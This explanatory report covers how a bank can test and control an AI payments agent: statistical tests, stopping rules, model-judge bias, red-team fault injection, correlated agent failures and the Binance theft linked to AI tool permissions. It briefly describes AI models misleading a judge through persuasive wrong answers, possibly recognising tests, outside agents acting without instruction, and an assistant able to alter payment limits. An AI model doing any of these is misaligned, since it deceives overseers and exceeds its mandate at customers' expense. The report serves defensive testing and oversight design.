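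The 32-day figure is a rough estimate. Another common formula, which NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* uses, gives about 10,700 payments, or 21 days. The formulas disagree because both rely on approximations that work poorly when events are this rare. Smaller rises take far longer to detect; one from 0.1% to 0.15% needs about 49,000 payments, or more than three months. The bank also has to wait about four weeks after the last payment to learn of most mistakes, so a 32-day test takes about two months.

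The limit of 22 harmful requests comes from the same numbers. In 16,000 payments, a version as good as the champion would make 16 harmful requests on average and stay within the limit 94% of the time. A version with twice the champion's rate of harmful requests would make 32 on average and stay within the limit only 4% of the time.

### What helps when two months is too long

The bank can count near misses, which are more common than harm. If the champion skips the search for the shop's refund in 1% of cases, the bank can detect a rise to 2% with about 1,600 challenger payments, which take just over three days to collect. But near misses are useful only if they are linked to the harm. For example, a challenger could search every time and still accept more forged receipts.

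Seeded cases are probably the best shortcut. Harm is rare partly because few requests are dangerous. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 requests are dangerous and the champion wrongly tries to pay 10 of them. The bank can give both versions 300 dangerous requests in a test copy overnight. The champion should try to pay about 30 and a version twice as bad about 60, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Like the fixed test cases, seeded cases cover only known kinds of fraud and error.

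With stratified review, staff check more of the riskiest payments instead of waiting for complaints. They might review the 50 challenger payments a day with the highest risk scores and one in 20 of the other 450. At 5 minutes each, this takes about 6 hours a day. But the small sample gives weak evidence about the low-scoring payments. After 32 days, staff would have reviewed 720 of the 14,400 payments in that group. Even if they found no harmful ones, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 60 in the group.

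The bank can also weight mistakes by severity. At the earlier costs of £2,000 for a harmful payment and £40 for a wrongly blocked one, two extra harmful payments would cancel out the savings from 100 fewer wrongly blocked ones. This weighting makes the trade-off explicit but hardly shortens the test, because a few expensive payments still dominate the total. The bank should also keep the separate limit on harmful requests, so that blocking fewer legitimate payments cannot offset more fraud.

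### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Managers will want to see the results every day and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what this does to a test with a 5% false alarm rate when two treatments are equally good:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
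| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Each additional check of the results during a test raises the probability of finding a significant difference by chance. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated comparisons of poker-playing AI agents with no real difference between them. Checking an ordinary confidence interval continuously led to a false finding 61% of the time.

Pocock recommends planning the number of looks and making each test stricter. With five looks, the bank would stop only if a result had less than a 1.58% probability of arising by chance. In one lymphoma trial, that probability was between 1.58% and 5% at the fifth analysis, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive". He also advised some secrecy about interim results, because they can affect how participants behave. Similarly, the bank's reviewers might judge the challenger more harshly if they heard it was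 losing.

### A stopping rule that allows daily checks

Some tests stay valid however often the bank checks the results. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents one for comparing errors in two versions of a program. If both versions are equally good, the chance that the next error comes from a given version equals that version's share of traffic. A challenger that receives 5% of the bank's traffic should then account for 5% of harmful requests. If the challenger's rate of harmful requests is twice the champion's, it should account for 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%.

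This gives a simple rule:

1. Start a score at 1.
2. For each harmful request by the challenger, multiply the score by 1.90 (9.5% divided by 5%).
3. For each harmful request by the champion, multiply it by 0.95 (90.5% divided by 95%).
4. Stop the test if the score reaches 20.

For example:

| Day | Challenger's harmful requests so far | Champion's harmful requests so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
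| 5 | 4 | 46 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 96 | 5.8 |
| 14 | 14 | 133 | 12.6 |
| 17 | 17 | 160 | 23.3, stop |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains such scores as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. If the versions are equally good, the game is fair, since 5% × 1.90 + 95% × 0.95 is 1, apart from rounding. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% even if the bank checks after every payment. If the challenger's true rate has doubled, the rule stops the test after about 18 days on average. Netflix has used tests of this general kind to stop faulty software releases automatically, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022).

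The rule still works if a wave of fraud raises both versions' rates together, because it uses only the challenger's share. But it fails if staff look harder for the challenger's mistakes than for the champion's, or find them sooner. If one fraudster causes ten harmful requests, the bank should count them as a single event.

The bank should use this rule only to stop the test early, because a score below 20 does not show that the challenger is safe. It should still apply the limit of 22 once, at the end of the test.

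### What an automated release gate caught

Some developers let software make the decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, March 2026) describes an automated release gate for a marketing assistant made up of eight cooperating agents. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times on sets of 13 to 133 test scenarios. It promoted a version if it met all five thresholds, rolled it back if any result was below 70% of its target, and otherwise held it for a person to decide.

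| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context kept across messages | At least 90% | Always 100% |
| Response time that 95% of tests stayed within | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% to 100% |
| Answers with sources where needed | At least 80% | 50% to 100% |

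The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came at the very start, when only half the answers that needed sources had them. If the gate had not measured how many of these answers had sources, it would have promoted both runs.

The study is a useful demonstration but weak evidence that the gate prevents harm. The system had no outside customers, and the study uses the gate's own measure to decide which failures are severe. The gate also compares each version with fixed thresholds instead of with the previous version, so it would promote a new version that completed 82% of tasks even if the old one completed 98%.

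Two people and a language model also judged 60 of the test cases. The model rejected 9 of 40 answers that the gate had accepted, for problems such as invented product features. Most of the gate's rejections were for slow responses, which a judge reading the text would not notice, so a bank would need both kinds of check.

Comparing versions statistically helps, but not enough when the test set is small. Zeloni and colleagues simulated versions whose pass rate was 5 percentage points below the baseline. With 20 to 200 cases, the stricter setting of their gate still promoted 22% to 35% of these versions, compared with 29% to 42% for a simple comparison of pass rates. It also held or blocked 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed. The payments bank is looking for a rise of 0.1 points, so a gate like this can screen out obvious failures before the live test but cannot replace the live test.

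### When a model judge favours one version

A language-model judge can score thousands of cases from both versions, but its errors distort the comparison. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge would pass 84% of the answers from an agent that is right 90% of the time (90% × 90% + 10% × 30%) and 78% from one that is right 80% of the time, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as 6.

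The bank can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates:

true rate = (judge's pass rate − 30%) / (90% − 30%)

The correction is dangerous if the judge treats the two versions differently. Suppose the champion is right 85% of the time and the challenger 80%, but the challenger defends its wrong answers so persuasively that the judge passes 60% of them. The judge then passes 81% of the champion's answers and 84% of the challenger's. If the bank applies the formula above to both, it gets 85% and 90%. The correction has widened the challenger's apparent lead from 3 points to 5, although the challenger is actually 5 points worse.

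*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal with real models. On biology questions, the judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and the shared correction favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Staff should therefore label a sample of each version's cases and calculate the judge's error rates for each version separately. Zeloni and colleagues require at least 100 labelled cases for a serious check, and a new check whenever the judge changes. One cheap judge in their tests produced perfectly formatted verdicts and plausible explanations but was barely better than guessing.

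Even a good judge cannot measure rare harm. If it catches 90% of harmful payments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, its flag rate rises only from 2.09% to 2.18% when the share of harmful payments doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. The bank should use the judge for common outcomes, such as whether a message is clear, and use its own records and staff to measure harm.

### Check each group of customers

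An average can improve while some customers get worse service. For the main measure, the results might look like this:

| Customers | Share of cases | Champion settles correctly | Challenger settles correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a screen reader | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| All others | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Total | 100% | 90% | 91.9% |

The challenger passes on its overall score, but one in five customers with a screen reader now gets a wrong or incomplete answer. The test included 800 such cases, so the 10-point fall is about seven standard errors, too large to be chance. The bank should fix the fault before release, or have staff handle these customers' cases until it is fixed.

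Rare harm is much harder to check by group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers apply the rule of three to subgroups too. By this rule, if none of the group's 800 payments is harmful, its true rate of harm could still be 0.375%, nearly four times the champion's average. Seeded cases written for each group can partly make up for the lack of data.

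False alarms add up across groups, as they do across drift charts, so the bank should list the groups beforehand and test each at a stricter significance level, such as 0.25% for 20 groups. Investigators sometimes need to follow up a suspicion that arises during the test. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a method that stays valid when they choose the groups as they go.

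### If the supplier retires the old model first

A two-month test may not be possible when the supplier decides when to switch off the champion's model. Suppose it does so 38 days after the test begins. The bank then has nearly complete results only for payments from the first ten days, because later payments are less than four weeks old. In those 5,000 payments, the challenger made 6 harmful requests. That is close to the 5 expected from the champion, but the challenger's true rate could be as high as 0.24%.

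The bank cannot say that the challenger passed, but it can still defend using it under tighter limits. At a rate of 0.24%, the challenger would make 24 harmful requests a day. If the bank lowers the largest payment allowed without approval from £2,500 to £800, those requests could cost at most £19,200 a day without approval, slightly less than the champion's £20,000 before other checks. Harmful payments that reviewers wrongly approve would add to this. The lower limit would also require more reviewers, about 11 if 1,000 refunds a day fall between £800 and £2,500. If the bank cannot find them, it should let ordinary software pay the simplest refunds and accept delays for the rest.

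The signatories should record the retirement date, the results so far, the 0.24% figure, the temporary limits and the date the exception ends. The bank will keep counting harmful requests after the switch, but it will have no champion to compare against, so it should run the seeded cases on both versions before the old one is retired and keep the results.

Raising the limit of 22 after seeing the data would be much harder to defend, as would starting the test late when the supplier had given three months' notice. Two months of testing fits into the notice period only if the bank has the new version ready within the first few weeks.

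## Test the controls together and find what they miss

A temporary limit of £800 protects the bank only if the enforcement point applies it to every payment. The tests described so far compare versions of the agent, so they would not reveal a limit that someone forgot to load, an approval that never expires or an old route to the payment system. To find such faults, someone has to provoke failures deliberately and check whether the controls respond.

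### Who should run the tests

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) write that a good tester needs the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them and enough influence to get them fixed. (Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names.) The bank's developers have the competence, but they would rather finish than find another fault. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see the same conflict in the whole firm, which has an incentive to conclude that its controls work. They want firms to register their hypotheses before testing and give outside academics the right to publish the results, whatever they are. A bank will probably refuse publication because the results would help attackers. It can still write down the pass criteria first and have internal audit or an outside firm run the tests.

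Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, go further and propose permanent monitoring software that independent auditors would host and maintain. The paper presents a design but no measurements, and the software would need access to customers' data.

The tester should also combine faults. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, says ordinary control testing examines individual steps, while auditors of agents must test whole paths, including unexpected ones (quoted in Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*).

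A simulation by Nagaraj and Lee shows how testing risks separately can understate losses. An attack makes an agent's harmful actions more frequent, larger and harder to reverse at the same time. Multiplying the separate averages for these three factors gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. The inputs are invented, but risks could also rise together at the bank, where one flood of suspicious requests might both slow the fraud list and tire the reviewers.

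### Faults to cause on purpose

The tester seeds known violations by sending forbidden requests, such as a second refund for the same sofa or a payment to a listed account. Some should start as customer messages and run through the whole system. The agent may decline to make these requests, which would leave the enforcement point untested, so the tester should also send some straight to the enforcement point, as a hijacked agent would. The tests should include permitted requests as well, to catch a check that refuses everything.

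Testers should switch off the fraud list and confirm that payments stop and wait. A list that keeps returning yesterday's data is more dangerous because it causes no error. To test for this, they should freeze the copy of the list that the check uses, add a new fraudulent account to the original, and see whether a payment to that account goes through.

In one test, the tester delays an approval until after it expires. In another, the approval arrives on time, but the tester changes the receiving account before the payment leaves. Neither payment should go through.

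The tester rehearses a shutdown by ordering a stop at night, as in the earlier drill, but without warning the staff on duty. Each minute between the order and the last payment leaving could cost about £14,000.

In one test, someone who was not involved in a decision rebuilds it from the log, using the recorded facts and the rule version to work out what the enforcement point should have decided. Software can repeat this for every payment, but a person should do some by hand to check whether the log makes sense. The tester should also compare the payment system's own records with the log. If a payment was sent but the log contains no decision about it, the payment bypassed the enforcement point.

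The whole plan fits in a table:

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Sends 300 forbidden and 300 permitted requests to the enforcement point | No forbidden payment runs, and every permitted one does |
| Risk score | Sends 300 harmful payments that pass the fixed rules | The score flags at least 277 |
| Missing data | Takes the fraud list offline for ten minutes | No payment leaves unchecked, and staff get an alert within five minutes |
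| Old data | Freezes the fraud list | Payments wait once the data are an hour old |
| Approval | Approves one payment late and changes another after approval | Neither runs |
| Shutdown | Orders a stop at 2:00 in the morning | The last payment leaves within 60 seconds, and staff account for all payments in progress within an hour |
| Log | Matches a day's payments to decisions and rebuilds 30 by hand | Every payment has a decision, and all 30 agree |
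| Combined faults | Removes one reviewer, slows the fraud list and adds 200 suspicious but harmless requests and 40 harmful ones | No payment skips a check, and reviewers catch at least 26 of the 40 |

The pass mark of 277 allows for chance. A score that truly catches 95% of harmful payments would pass about 98% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass about one time in ten. The last row uses a catch rate of 65%. Below that rate, the bank would do better to block flagged payments than review them. The test makes no allowance for chance with fixed rules, because one forbidden payment getting through proves a fault.

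The combined test should use several mild faults at once. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, a moderate attack on every weak point at the same time raised harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times each limit, while no change made alone exceeded all the limits. The tester should also make the seeded messages look like real ones, in case the agent recognises a test.

The bank might run the full plan every quarter and whenever the agent gets a new tool or a higher limit. Dimitriadis recommends a reassessment, scaled to the risk, after any change of model, tool connection, prompt or mandate. If a test fails, the bank should lower the agent's limits, fix the fault and repeat the whole plan, since the fix may have broken another check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would also measure the controls' side effects, including harmless actions blocked and delays to customers. If a shutdown takes a minute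 to start but two days to reverse, the bank should improve the process.

### Agents can pass every check and discriminate together

An agent can treat every customer by the same rule and still contribute to an unfair result. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show this with lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one has thin files, meaning short credit histories, so the lender's estimates for that group are less certain. Each agent lowers its estimate when it is uncertain:

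score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

The paper's simulation uses uncertainties of 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. Suppose a lender approves scores of at least 0.50, and two applicants, one with each kind of file, both have an estimate of 0.70. At a caution of 0.3, they score 0.61 and 0.505, and both get the loan. If the caution rises to 0.5, they score 0.55 and 0.375, and the lender refuses the applicant with the thin file. The local check never fails, because it tests only whether two people with the same score get the same decision, and they always do.

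The simulation had 200 such components, each adjusting its caution in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, without one violation of the local check. The researchers then added a monitor for the gap. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system restricted a tenth of the components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

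These results are weaker evidence about groups of agents than they seem. The settings make caution rise at every step, so the gap is bound to grow. The components are formulas, not language models, and the monitor measures the gap exactly and immediately. The same unfairness could arise with a single agent, because the formula penalises thin files however many agents use it. The paper proves that a check for consistent treatment does not measure outcomes. This matters because such a check is easy to write and can be mistaken for a fairness test.

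A gap in pass rates between groups of applicants is harder to find when several agents each handle one stage. Suppose a loan application passes through five agents, and each passes 98% of ordinary applicants and 95% of those with thin credit files. If the bank tolerates a gap of 5 points at each stage, every agent is within the limit. But 90% of ordinary applicants get through all five stages, compared with 77% of those with thin files, a gap of 13 points.

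The paper proposes monitoring the whole population of agents. Its main indicator compares the current mix of decisions with the expected mix:

indicator = 1 − (Jensen-Shannon divergence / ln 2)

A value of 1 means the two mixes are identical. In a second simulation, this indicator warned a median of 65 steps before a visible violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The researchers built that simulation so that harmless actions shifted first, which favors the indicator. Like the divergence itself, the indicator would barely register the payments agent's earlier fall in escalations. It can also miss discrimination completely if one group's refusals rise while another's fall.

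It is better to measure the final outcome for each group, from the first message to the last decision. The bank may not know customers' ethnicity or disability, and guessing would add errors and raise privacy problems. It can at least start by grouping customers by facts it already holds, such as how long someone has been a customer.

Closing the gap also costs money. Caution about thin files is reasonable because a high estimate based on little data is more often wrong, so simply approving more of these applicants would probably lead to more defaults. It seems better to ask for more evidence, such as rent payments, and have a person review refusals. With 200 thin-file applicants a day, the five agents would refuse about 45. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 15 hours a day, or two full-time reviewers.

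### Agents that share a model can fail together

Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank can't rely on its agents' failures averaging out when the agents run on one underlying model, because one trick or bad update can affect them all. If the causes were unrelated, 20 agents that each failed one day a year would almost never all fail on the same day.

Their argument uses a standard property of risk measures. When losses are unrelated, the total risk is smaller than the sum of the separate risks, and the difference is the credit for diversification. When all the losses rise and fall together, the total risk equals the sum and the credit is zero. By this argument, a fleet of agents on a shared model should get no credit.

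Their own simulation gives a less extreme answer. It estimates the protection each agent needs against a loss at the 99th percentile:

| Agents | Amount needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 agents with unrelated failures | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |

Each agent is about five times as expensive to protect when the agents share a model as it would be if they were independent. But $782 is still 65% less than $2,245, so the shared fleet keeps most of the benefit. The simulation sets the correlation behind attacks at 0.55, while the paper's advice to firms is based on a correlation "near one" between failures.

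Nagaraj and Lee did not measure either figure. They call their numbers illustrative and say that estimating them from real deployments remains an open problem. For ordinary mistakes, near-perfect correlation looks unlikely. Khatchadourian found that even one model, given the same case three times, did not always reach the same decision. For an outage, a withdrawn model or a faulty update from the supplier, it is close to true by definition. The bank should plan for these shared events as if every agent on the model fails at once, and estimate the overlap in ordinary mistakes from its own test cases. (A monitor on the same model counts as one of those agents.)

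The cheapest protection is a joint limit on the agents' total payments. If 20 agents can each pay out £50,000 a day, a shared fault could cost £1 million before anyone responds. A joint limit of £300,000 caps that loss, but on a busy day it also stops legitimate payments, which staff then have to handle.

A second model from another supplier protects against more failures but takes more work. The bank has to write separate instructions for it, repeat the ten-day null test and the two-month live test, and track two suppliers' retirement dates. The second model should handle perhaps a tenth of payments at all times, because a backup that never runs may fail when the bank needs it. The contract also has to guarantee enough capacity for the second model to take over the other nine tenths.

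Agents can fail together even if they use different models. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that this can happen when agents rely more on each other's output under stress. For example, one bad fraud warning could spread through every agent that accepts it. Agents should therefore check important claims against the bank's records, although this takes extra lookups and time.

For irreversible harm, the two researchers trust only prevention, such as never giving the agent the power to take the harmful action. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop the action in time. That assumption fits a payment sent automatically but is too strong for one that waits for approval.

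A single bank also cannot tell how many others depend on the same model. Kurshan and colleagues note that finance relies on models from a few suppliers, and propose that regulators run their own agents on anonymised data from many firms. This could reveal a shared fault sooner, but it would also create a valuable target for attackers, and the regulators' agents would need to use different models from the firms'.

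### Customers bring agents that the bank does not run

All the controls so far rely on the bank knowing which agent it is dealing with. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major American banks were finding unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents phoned call centres or seemed to act without the customer's instructions.

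Mills reported, largely from unnamed sources, that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents and that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks already allowed read-only access or were moving towards it. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". One executive told Mills that it was hard to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer had authorised one, so the customer may have requested an action that looked independent.

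Blocking agents based on their behaviour would also block many people. Suppose 2,000 of the bank's 200,000 customers use an agent, and a detector flags 90% of those agents but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would block 1,800 agents and 1,980 people, some of whom may just be using a screen reader or a password manager.

Verifiable identity would let the agent prove who it is instead. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until they can verify an agent's credentials and mandate. Under the system he describes, an agent could show that a verified person had authorised it to do certain things within set limits. For the woman with the sofa, the mandate might allow a claim of up to £2,000 for one charge, payable only to her own account.

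| What the bank wants to know | Does a signed mandate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which agent is this, and who authorised it? | Yes |
| What may it do, and up to what amount? | Yes |
| Has the customer withdrawn permission? | Only if the bank can check at that moment |
| Did a website trick the agent into this request? | No |
| Did a fraudster persuade the customer to sign? | No |
| Is this login really an agent with the customer's password? | No |

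A common identity system is also some way off. Daly describes separate schemes in the Nordic countries and Singapore, an EU identity wallet that may miss its deadline in some member states, and a patchwork of digital licences in American states. These schemes mostly identify people, so a standard is still needed for linking a person to an agent.

Until one exists, read-only access is the most sensible compromise. The customer's agent can find the duplicate charge and draft the claim, and she submits it herself in the bank's app. This takes her a minute and removes much of the convenience for people who want an agent to pay their bills. It also leaves a privacy risk, because the agent can still pass on what it reads.

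### The bank's own tools can be turned against it

On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in crypto history. Binance pointed to a gap in its system for approving transactions, according to *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer. The lawyer draws the general lesson that a valid login does not make an action legitimate.

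A second control, staff permissions, also seems to have been too weak. In late November a co-chief executive said Binance had loosened some staff permissions during this year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that the broad access granted for internal AI tools may be linked to the theft, but that nobody has yet established the final technical cause. Binance therefore probably lacked narrow permissions and a check on the transaction itself.

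The payments bank could have the same weakness even if its payments agent works perfectly. Suppose its engineers use an AI assistant to edit software. The assistant cannot send money, but with an engineer's login it might add an account to the verified list or raise the £2,500 limit. The enforcement point would then apply the altered rules correctly and let through payments that the original rules would have stopped.

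The Korean column recommends separate rights to read, change and send. For the bank, this means the assistant can read the payment rules and draft a change, but cannot put one into force. Two people should approve each change on a system that the assistant cannot reach. With ten changes a week and 15 minutes per approver, this takes five hours of staff time a week. It also delays urgent corrections, so one person should be able to tighten a limit alone.

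Binance has made similar repairs, rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*. It is also limiting staff to the information their jobs require and bringing in three outside security firms, EconoTimes reports. After the theft, it ran a mock attack on its own employees, and seven failed, according to InternetUA.

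The payments bank should therefore assume that an attacker will sooner or later get an employee's login, and add this case to its test plan. The tester uses an ordinary engineer's login and the AI assistant to try to add a new receiving account, raise a limit and delete the record of both changes. The bank passes only if all three attempts fail and someone on duty gets an alert.
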